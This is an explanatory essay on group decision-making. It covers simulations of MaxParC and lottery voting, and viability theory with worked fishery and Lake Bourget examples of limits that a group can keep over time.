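Heitzig and colleagues compared ten voting methods on almost three million simulated decisions. Some simulated voters had random preferences, some belonged to blocs with similar views, and others preferred options close to their own position on a political map. Their behavior ranged from voting honestly to coordinating their votes strategically. Each simulation included opinion polls, a main vote and a period in which voters could change their ballots.

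On a scale where 0% is a voter's least preferred option and 100% is her favourite, average satisfaction was about 67% for four common majority methods, including plurality voting, and 57% for random ballot. MaxParC and the Nash Lottery both scored 61%. The Nash Lottery sets the options' chances of winning to maximise the product of voters' average ratings.

| Use of chance | MaxParC | Nash Lottery |
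|---|---|---|
| Randomness compared with random ballot (entropy) | 56% | 77% |
| Average chance of the likeliest winner | 69% | 56% |
| Decisions with a certain winner | 19% | 11% |

Majority methods produced somewhat higher welfare on average, but the results depended on voters' preferences and on how heavily the measure weighted inequality. When preferences were purely random, methods that share power proportionally did better on a measure that penalises inequality. They did worse in two of the models based on a political map, where a central option often suits most people better than a lottery.

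Heitzig and colleagues also compared MaxParC with range voting, in which the option with the highest total rating wins. In more than 75% of decisions, the utility gap between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the difference in average utility between the two methods. They conclude that fairness lowers average utility only slightly compared with the inequality that majority rule produces. But the comparison doesn't show how much of that inequality MaxParC would remove. The welfare figures also depend on comparing different people's gains, which MaxParC doesn't require.

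They also ran an online experiment in which 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide small payments, with computer players filling in when necessary. After trying both methods, 32% chose MaxParC over plurality voting, compared with the 44.8% predicted for purely self-interested voters. People were more likely to choose plurality voting if their interests usually matched the majority's or if they found MaxParC difficult. A group may therefore struggle to adopt MaxParC if its majority has to agree first.

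### The objection to deciding by lot

Many people would object to leaving an important decision to chance. Heitzig and colleagues largely agree. They note that few people would want to elect a government by flipping a coin, and they recommend their methods for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where good and bad luck can even out.

They also argue that chance mainly gives voters a reason to compromise, and that MaxParC would rarely need it. Their simulations don't support the second claim, since the winner was certain in only 19% of decisions. Real groups might do better if they could discuss and design compromises, but the simulations didn't test that.

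Frequent voting also raises the chance that an unlikely option will eventually win. If 1% of voters insist on a disastrous option, it has a 1% chance of winning each vote, and about a 63% chance of winning at least once in 100 votes. Heitzig and colleagues therefore say that no option on the ballot should violate anyone's basic rights, so the group has to agree on those limits before it votes.

A group doesn't need a lottery if it can divide what it is deciding about. Instead of a 20% chance of winning, one side could get 20% of the seats in a parliament or 20% of a council's budget. But two towns on the same river can't divide its water level this way.

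## Keeping a shared system acceptable to everyone over time

Two towns that share a river may never agree on the best water level, but each can usually name levels it would accept. One might need at least two metres for its boats, while the other floods above four. As long as the level stays between two and four metres, both can accept it, and neither has to say how much boats matter compared with dry streets.

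The consent rule described earlier compares a proposal with the baseline only once. But the towns need the river to stay acceptable year after year, and a level that suits both today may make a flood unavoidable later. Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, deals with problems of this kind. *Viability Theory* (2018), a short statement by the French research institute Irstea, describes it as a search for all the solutions that satisfy a set of limits, rather than a single best one. The parties can then discuss which of these solutions to choose.

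### The viability kernel

A viability model describes the state of a system, such as the level of a river, and the actions the group can take, such as opening a sluice. It also specifies how the state changes after each action. The parties then set limits on the states, the actions or both.

The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which some course of action keeps the system within every limit forever. If the system starts outside the kernel, it will eventually break a limit, whatever the group does.

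A simple algorithm finds the kernel:

1. List every state that meets all the limits today.
2. Delete any state from which no allowed action leads to a state on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

The second step has to be repeated because a state may look safe only until a later round deletes the state it leads to. After ten rounds, the list contains exactly the states from which the group can stay within every limit for at least ten more steps. As *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) explains, if the list stops shrinking, the remaining states form the kernel. From each of them, at least one action leads to a state still on the list, so the group can stay within the limits indefinitely.

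### A fishery with two limits

Doyen, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *From no whinge scenarios to viability tree*, explain the kernel with a simple fishery. Suppose that if the stock of fish is x this year, next year's stock will be

2x / (1 + x/100) − catch.

Without fishing, a small stock nearly doubles each year, and a stock of 100 stays the same. Conservationists want the stock never to fall below 20, and fishers want to catch at least 15 every year.

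A stock of 22 meets the conservationists' limit and lets the fishers take the 15 they need. It grows to 36.1, and the catch reduces it to 21.1. The next year it grows to 34.8, and another catch of 15 leaves 19.8, which is below the conservationists' limit. The fishers could prevent this by taking slightly less, but their catch would then be below their own minimum.

A stock of 25 grows to 40, and a catch of 15 brings it back to 25, so the fishery can repeat this for ever. Any larger stock is safe too. The kernel therefore starts at 25, although the conservationists asked for only 20. The algorithm gradually approaches the same answer:

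| Rounds of deletion | Lowest stock still on the list |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 23.7 |
| 10 | 24.6 |
| 20 | 24.97 |

This kernel is easy to find because a larger stock makes both limits easier to meet. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) uses the same kind of property to estimate kernels in more complicated fisheries and notes that computing them is hard in general.

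### Limits that can't be kept together

The stock grows fastest at about 41, when it adds 17.2 a year. If the fishers insist on catching 18 a year, the stock shrinks whatever its size, so the kernel is empty.

The problem could take decades to appear. With a catch of 18, a stock that starts at 100 first falls below 20 in the 33rd year. Someone who checked only the first 30 years would approve the plan. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) avoids this mistake by defining carrying capacity so that the system must meet the limits throughout the planning period and end it inside the kernel.

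Two limits can also be incompatible even when each can be met by itself. The fishery can keep its stock above 65 if the fishers take little enough, and it can provide a yearly catch of 15 if the stock is allowed to fall below 65. But a stock of 65 grows by only 13.8 a year, and a larger stock grows even more slowly, so a yearly catch of 15 eventually pushes the stock below 65.

| Lowest stock allowed | Lowest catch allowed | Starting stocks in the kernel |
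|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 25 or more |
| 40 | 15 | 40 or more |
| 60 | 15 | 60 or more |
| 65 | 0 | 65 or more |
| 65 | 15 | None |
| 20 | 18 | None |

For any stock limit from 25 to 60, the kernel starts at the limit itself, because a stock of that size grows by at least 15 a year. (The formula that Doyen and colleagues print for the start of the kernel doesn't cover this case. With a stock limit of 30, it gives 60, although a stock of 30 can sustain a catch of 16.)

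One party's limit can help another party. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) considers a predator and its prey, with a minimum stock and a minimum catch for each. In a similar model, *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* shows that a higher minimum stock of prey lets managers guarantee a larger catch of predators. People who fish for the predator therefore have a reason to support a limit that protects its food.

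### "No whinge" policies

Doyen and colleagues take their title from J. G. Pope, who suggested in 1983 that a fishery should aim for the "minimum sustainable whinge". Pope included the word "sustainable" because measures that stop complaints now, such as subsidies, can cause worse ones later. Regulators can often find out what fishers, shoppers, processing workers and conservationists would each refuse to accept, even though they may not know how each group would rank every possible policy.

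Doyen and colleagues use "no-whinge space" for the states that meet everyone's limits today, and "no-whinge kernel" for the states from which those limits can be met forever. In the fishery example, a stock of 22 is in the space but not the kernel, because everyone's limits are met now but someone's will soon be broken.

Moving from the space to the kernel can add limits that no group set. Neither the conservationists nor the fishers set a maximum catch, but the fishery needs one to stay in the kernel. The fishers can take between 15 and 32.1 from a stock of 40, but must take exactly 15 from a stock of 25. Doyen and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is common, with harvests having both a minimum and a maximum while biodiversity has only a minimum. They call the shape a "viability tree" because, on a chart with one axis per goal, the biodiversity branch can grow without limit.

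Nature is less predictable than this fishery, so they also define a version of the kernel that includes chance. It requires a high probability, such as 99%, that every limit holds for the whole period. This is much stricter than a 99% chance each year, because small yearly risks add up.

### When the parties disagree about how the system works

The kernel depends on a prediction of what each action will do, and the parties may predict different effects. A mayor and a farmers' representative might agree on how clean a lake should be but disagree about how quickly it recovers from pollution. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2023) lets each party keep its own model. The parties must still agree on what to measure, which actions are allowed, and a set of desirable states that meets everyone's limits.

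An obvious method is to compute a kernel for each party and keep the states that appear in all of them. This can fail. Suppose Ann and Bob share a system with four acceptable states and only one possible action in each, but make different predictions:

| Current state | Ann's prediction | Bob's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 |
| 2 | Stays at 2 | Breaks a limit |
| 3 | Breaks a limit | Stays at 3 |
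| 4 | Stays at 4 | Stays at 4 |

Ann's kernel contains states 1, 2 and 4, and Bob's contains states 1, 3 and 4. Both therefore consider state 1 safe, but for incompatible reasons. Ann expects the system to move next to state 2, where Bob expects disaster, while Bob expects it to move to state 3, where Ann expects disaster. Whichever of them is right, they will disagree about whether the system is safe after its next step.

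Alvarez and colleagues find the same problem in a model of a lake. One state is on the edge of the mayor's kernel, so the mayor thinks the only safe action is to cut pollution as fast as possible. The farmers' representative also considers this state safe and accepts the cut. But the mayor expects the lake to pass next through states outside the representative's kernel.

A consensus solution is a set of states that everyone can accept, and it must meet two requirements. Each party must believe, based on its own model, that the system can stay in the set forever. Every state in the set must also have at least one action that all the parties consider safe. The parties don't have to agree about what will happen next, because they can take the action, measure the result, and choose again.

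In the example, the only consensus solution is state 4 by itself. We can find it by changing the second step of the algorithm so that a state stays on the list only if the same action leads to a listed state under every model. The first round deletes state 2 because of Bob's prediction and state 3 because of Ann's. The second round deletes state 1, because Ann and Bob each predict that it leads to a state that has been deleted.

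The guaranteed viability kernel is the set of states from which the group can stay within every limit, whichever prediction turns out to be right. Disagreement between the parties counts as uncertainty, just as unpredictable weather would. Alvarez and colleagues prove that if a guaranteed kernel covers everyone's model and isn't empty, it is a consensus solution.

The general method can be too cautious. Suppose one party thinks two quantities in the model are 2.1 and 100, and another thinks they are 2.2 and 80. The method accounts for every combination in those ranges, including 2.2 with 100, which neither party believes, so the guaranteed kernel may be smaller than it needs to be.

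### Lake Bourget

Alvarez and colleagues apply the method to Lake Bourget, the largest lake entirely within France. Phosphorus, which now comes mainly from farming, can make the lake eutrophic, so rich in nutrients that algae and bacteria thrive at the expense of other life. About 300 tons of phosphorus entered the lake in 1974, compared with an average of just over 33 tons a year between 2004 and 2016.

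In their main model, L is the amount of phosphorus entering the lake each year, divided by the lake's volume, and P is the concentration already there. The concentration changes at the rate

−bP + L + r × P^q / (m^q + P^q).

The lake loses phosphorus at rate b through outflow and sedimentation. The last term is the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. This release is small when the lake is clean, rises steeply around the concentration m, and levels off at r. A clean lake can therefore already be impossible to save, because the sediment will release phosphorus faster than farmers can cut the phosphorus they add.

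The study uses a hypothetical committee of four members. The first trusts the published figures. The second is unsure how steeply phosphorus release from the sediment rises, and the third is unsure how fast the lake loses phosphorus. The fourth uses a different formula, in which the sediment releases more phosphorus even when the lake is fairly clean.

All four want to let at least 25 tons of phosphorus enter the lake each year so that farming can continue, and to keep its concentration below 24.76 micrograms per litre. They also limit how much the input can change from one year to the next, to a fall of about 5.7 tons or a rise of twice that.

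With these limits, a laptop took about 16 minutes to find a region that all four members could accept. When Alvarez and colleagues lowered the maximum concentration to 15, a common region still existed. They then added a disagreement about m, with values from 26 to 27 instead of the published 26.9. The calculation took almost two hours and found no common region.

People can sometimes manage a lake together without settling a scientific dispute, but a little more disagreement may prevent it. The group can then relax its limits, allow stronger action, or try to narrow the disagreement with better measurements. The committee was invented, so the study doesn't show that real farmers and officials would accept the result. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system, which makes the method hard to apply to much more complicated systems.

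### Consent to each step or to the result

People can agree to every step of a plan and still object to where it leads. A conservationist who accepts any fall in a fish stock of up to 1 a year could let it drop from 60 to 20 over 40 years without objecting. If she instead compared each year's stock with the original 60 and refused any total fall of more than 10, she would stop the decline at 50.

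Judging the total isn't always stricter than judging each year. A plan that cuts the stock from 60 to 52 in one year fails her yearly test but passes her test of the total.

*Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) proves a similar result for teams whose members share a goal and tell the truth but understand different parts of the task. A team building a house, for example, may need an electrician and a plumber who can't judge each other's work. In the model, members take part in a step only if they understand enough of it. They judge either the step by itself ("memoryless" consent) or the total change since the start ("audited" consent).

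Progress in the model is like movement on a map. Suppose Ann understands only east-west movement, and Bob only north-south movement. Each measures how much of a movement they understand by the share of its squared length that lies along their own axis, and each requires at least 80%. The goal is one unit due east. Ann can move only in a direction 20 degrees north of east, and Bob can move only south.

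Ann moves until she is far enough east, which leaves the team 0.36 units too far north. She understands 88% of this step, so she accepts it. Bob then moves south to correct this, and he understands all of his step. So the plan works if they judge each step by itself. But the total change is now due east, and Bob understands none of it, so he refuses under audited consent.

The second example reverses the result. The goal is one unit east and 0.3 units north. Ann can move east alone, but the move north needs both of them. Ann understands none of the northward step and would refuse it by itself. But the total is 92% eastward, so she accepts it under audited consent. Bob now requires only 5%, and 8% of the total is northward, so he accepts it too.

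So neither kind of consent is stricter in general. Amornbunchornvej also shows that sometimes a team can succeed only by using one test for some steps and the other for the rest. Everyone in the model wants the same outcome and nobody bluffs, so the model describes failures of understanding rather than conflicts of values. But parties with opposed values also need to decide which kind of consent they are giving.

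A viability model can limit both the result and each step toward it. On Lake Bourget, the maximum phosphorus concentration limits the result, and it stays the same even if the lake gets dirtier. The maximum yearly cut in phosphorus limits each step, which protects farmers from a sudden change even if they would accept its final result.

### Do limits avoid weights?

Supporters of viability theory often present it as a way to avoid a common scale. *Decision-making and negotiation assistance using viability analysis*, a thesis about software for managing protected areas, says that users no longer have to combine their criteria or rank them by importance. One can object that users still weigh the criteria, but earlier, when they choose the limits.

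The fishery shows what the objection means. If the stock starts at 100, the largest catch that managers can guarantee for ever depends on the lowest stock they allow:

| Lowest stock allowed | Largest guaranteed yearly catch |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17.2 |
| 40 | 17.2 |
| 50 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 15 |
| 80 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0 |

A group that chooses a protected stock of 60 and a yearly catch of 15 over a stock of 50 and a catch of 16.7 has decided that ten more units of protected stock are worth giving up 1.7 units of catch a year. Like the council's spending on road barriers, this choice reveals only a bound on the rate at which the group would trade one for the other.

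Martinet (2009), in *Defining sustainability objectives*, accepts this and separates the two stages. The first is to find every combination of limits that the group can keep forever, as in the table. The second is to choose one, which requires ranking the combinations and is a normative choice. *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds for uncertain control systems* (2021) extends the first stage to systems with uncertainty by looking for combinations that the group can keep whatever happens.

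The first stage is useful even to people who can't complete the second. In the table, the fishers can agree to raise the minimum stock from 20 to 40 without losing any guaranteed catch. Martinet says the first stage involves no normative choice, although somebody still has to decide what to measure. If nobody measures jobs in the fishery, for instance, the table won't show what happens to them.

Limits don't always require weighing one party against another. The fishers might ask for 15 because they would go out of business with less, and the conservationists might ask for 20 because a smaller stock could collapse. If both limits can be met, nobody has to decide whose reason matters more. The objection is much stronger when the kernel is empty, because someone must then give way. The group could bargain over the limits instead of weighting them, as *Bargaining with Intertemporal Maximin Payoffs*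 (Martinet, Gajardo and De Lara, 2019) proposes.

A limit is also a crude description of what people want. Martinet compares it to a utility function that jumps from bad to good at a single point. Taken literally, a limit of 20 treats a stock of 19.9 as just as much a failure as a stock of zero, and a stock of 20.1 as no worse than one of 90. Very few conservationists would agree. Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp (2005), in *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, describe the choice of limits as "value-laden" and think it should be made through public discussion. Their analysis can show whether a set of limits is consistent, but not whether it is a good one.

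### Exaggerated limits

If a group promises to respect everyone's limits, each party has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Suppose the fishers need a catch of 15 and the conservationists need a stock of 20. If only the conservationists exaggerate and ask for 50, the kernel starts at 50 and they get a much larger protected stock. If only the fishers exaggerate and ask for 17, the kernel starts at 36.8 and they get a larger guaranteed catch. If both exaggerate, the kernel is empty, and an outsider would conclude that their demands are incompatible, although their real needs are not.

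Alvarez and colleagues assume that everyone gives their limits and beliefs to a trusted third party, such as software. This keeps the information private but doesn't ensure that it's true. A participant could exaggerate its beliefs instead of its limits. If a farmer falsely claimed to believe that the lake recovers very slowly without large cuts in phosphorus, the guaranteed kernel would have to allow for that, which would hurt the farmer. An environmental group could gain from the same lie, because it would make the committee more cautious about pollution.

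Doyen and colleagues suggest starting from current levels when setting limits, and letting the parties bargain mainly over how much risk they will accept. Current levels are harder to exaggerate than needs. But like any status quo baseline, this protects whoever is doing well now, and current levels may not last. If the fishers already take 18 a year, a limit based on today's catch makes the kernel empty.

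The group can also publish a table like the one above, so that each party can see what the others would lose if its demands were met. A conservationist who asks for 80 would then have to defend cutting the guaranteed catch from 17.2 to 8.9. This makes a very large exaggeration harder to hide, though the incentive to exaggerate remains.

### Choosing within the kernel

A group inside the kernel knows that it can stay safe, but it still has to decide what to do. Suppose the fish stock is 60, with limits of 20 and 15 as before. All three of these plans keep both limits for ever:

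| Plan | Catch this year | Catch in each later year | Stock from next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take as much as possible now | 50 | 15 | 25 |
| Aim for the largest lasting catch | 33.6 | 17.2 | 41.4 |
| Keep the stock as it is | 15 | 15 | 60 |

Fishers who need money now would choose the first plan. Those who expect to fish for at least nine years would get more fish in total from the second. Conservationists would choose the third. The limits have ruled out the worst plans, but the parties still disagree much as they did at the start.

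They do share a reason to avoid the first plan, because a stock of 25 leaves no margin for a bad year. If the stock before fishing were 10% smaller than expected one year, a catch of 15 would leave 21, and the same catch the next year would leave 19.7. Under the other two plans, the stock could survive such a year if the fishers went back to taking 15.

Eisenack and colleagues compare three rules for setting catches. In their model, scientists recommend a total catch, and two groups of fishers then negotiate for more. Exceeding the recommendation takes time and hurts their credibility, so they go over it by a limited amount.

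The first rule is to recommend a catch equal to the natural growth of the stock. If the fishers take more than the scientists recommend, the stock keeps shrinking. This can happen even if the scientists measure the growth perfectly, because they have not accounted for how the fishers will respond.

The second rule is to recommend whatever will produce the minimum acceptable catch after the negotiations. This keeps the fishery within both limits as long as it starts in the kernel, but the fishers never get more than the minimum, and a stock that starts outside the kernel may not recover.

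The third rule relies on a few observations that are easier to make than an exact count of the fish. For an established fishery, it works as follows:

| What the scientists see | What they do |
|---|---|
| The stock is growing | Recommend a larger catch |
| The stock is shrinking, but catches are above the minimum | Recommend a smaller catch |
| The stock is shrinking and catches are below the minimum | Stop all fishing until it recovers |
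| Fishers take less than the recommendation | Lower the recommendation |

Eisenack and colleagues find that this rule allows larger catches than the second and can bring a depleted fishery back into the kernel. To bring it back, the rule may have to break the fishers' limit for a while, so they would need to agree to that in advance. The model leaves out the cost of changing the recommendation often.

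Another approach uses a score only to choose among plans that respect the limits. Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, treat limits as minimal rights that every generation should have, and combine them with a measure of welfare. This brings back a single scale, but a party that objects to the scale can at least be sure that no one else's gain will push it below its limit.

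Martinet and colleagues use bargaining too. Each stakeholder cares about the worst level that some indicator ever reaches, such as the smallest yearly catch, and the stakeholders bargain over which levels to guarantee. For systems in which larger stocks help everyone, a simple decision rule gives a path that achieves those levels. Nobody can successfully reopen the deal later if any new deal must leave every stakeholder at least as well off as they would be with no deal.

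All of these methods assume that the group can carry out the plan it chooses. The kernel shows only that some course of action would work, and a fisher who expects others to cheat may see little point in holding back. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025) studies games in which leaving the viable region destroys all future benefits, so players stay inside it out of self-interest. That may be true of a fish stock that collapses completely, but not of one that falls from 20 to 19, which breaks the conservationists' limit while leaving the fishers almost as much to catch as before.
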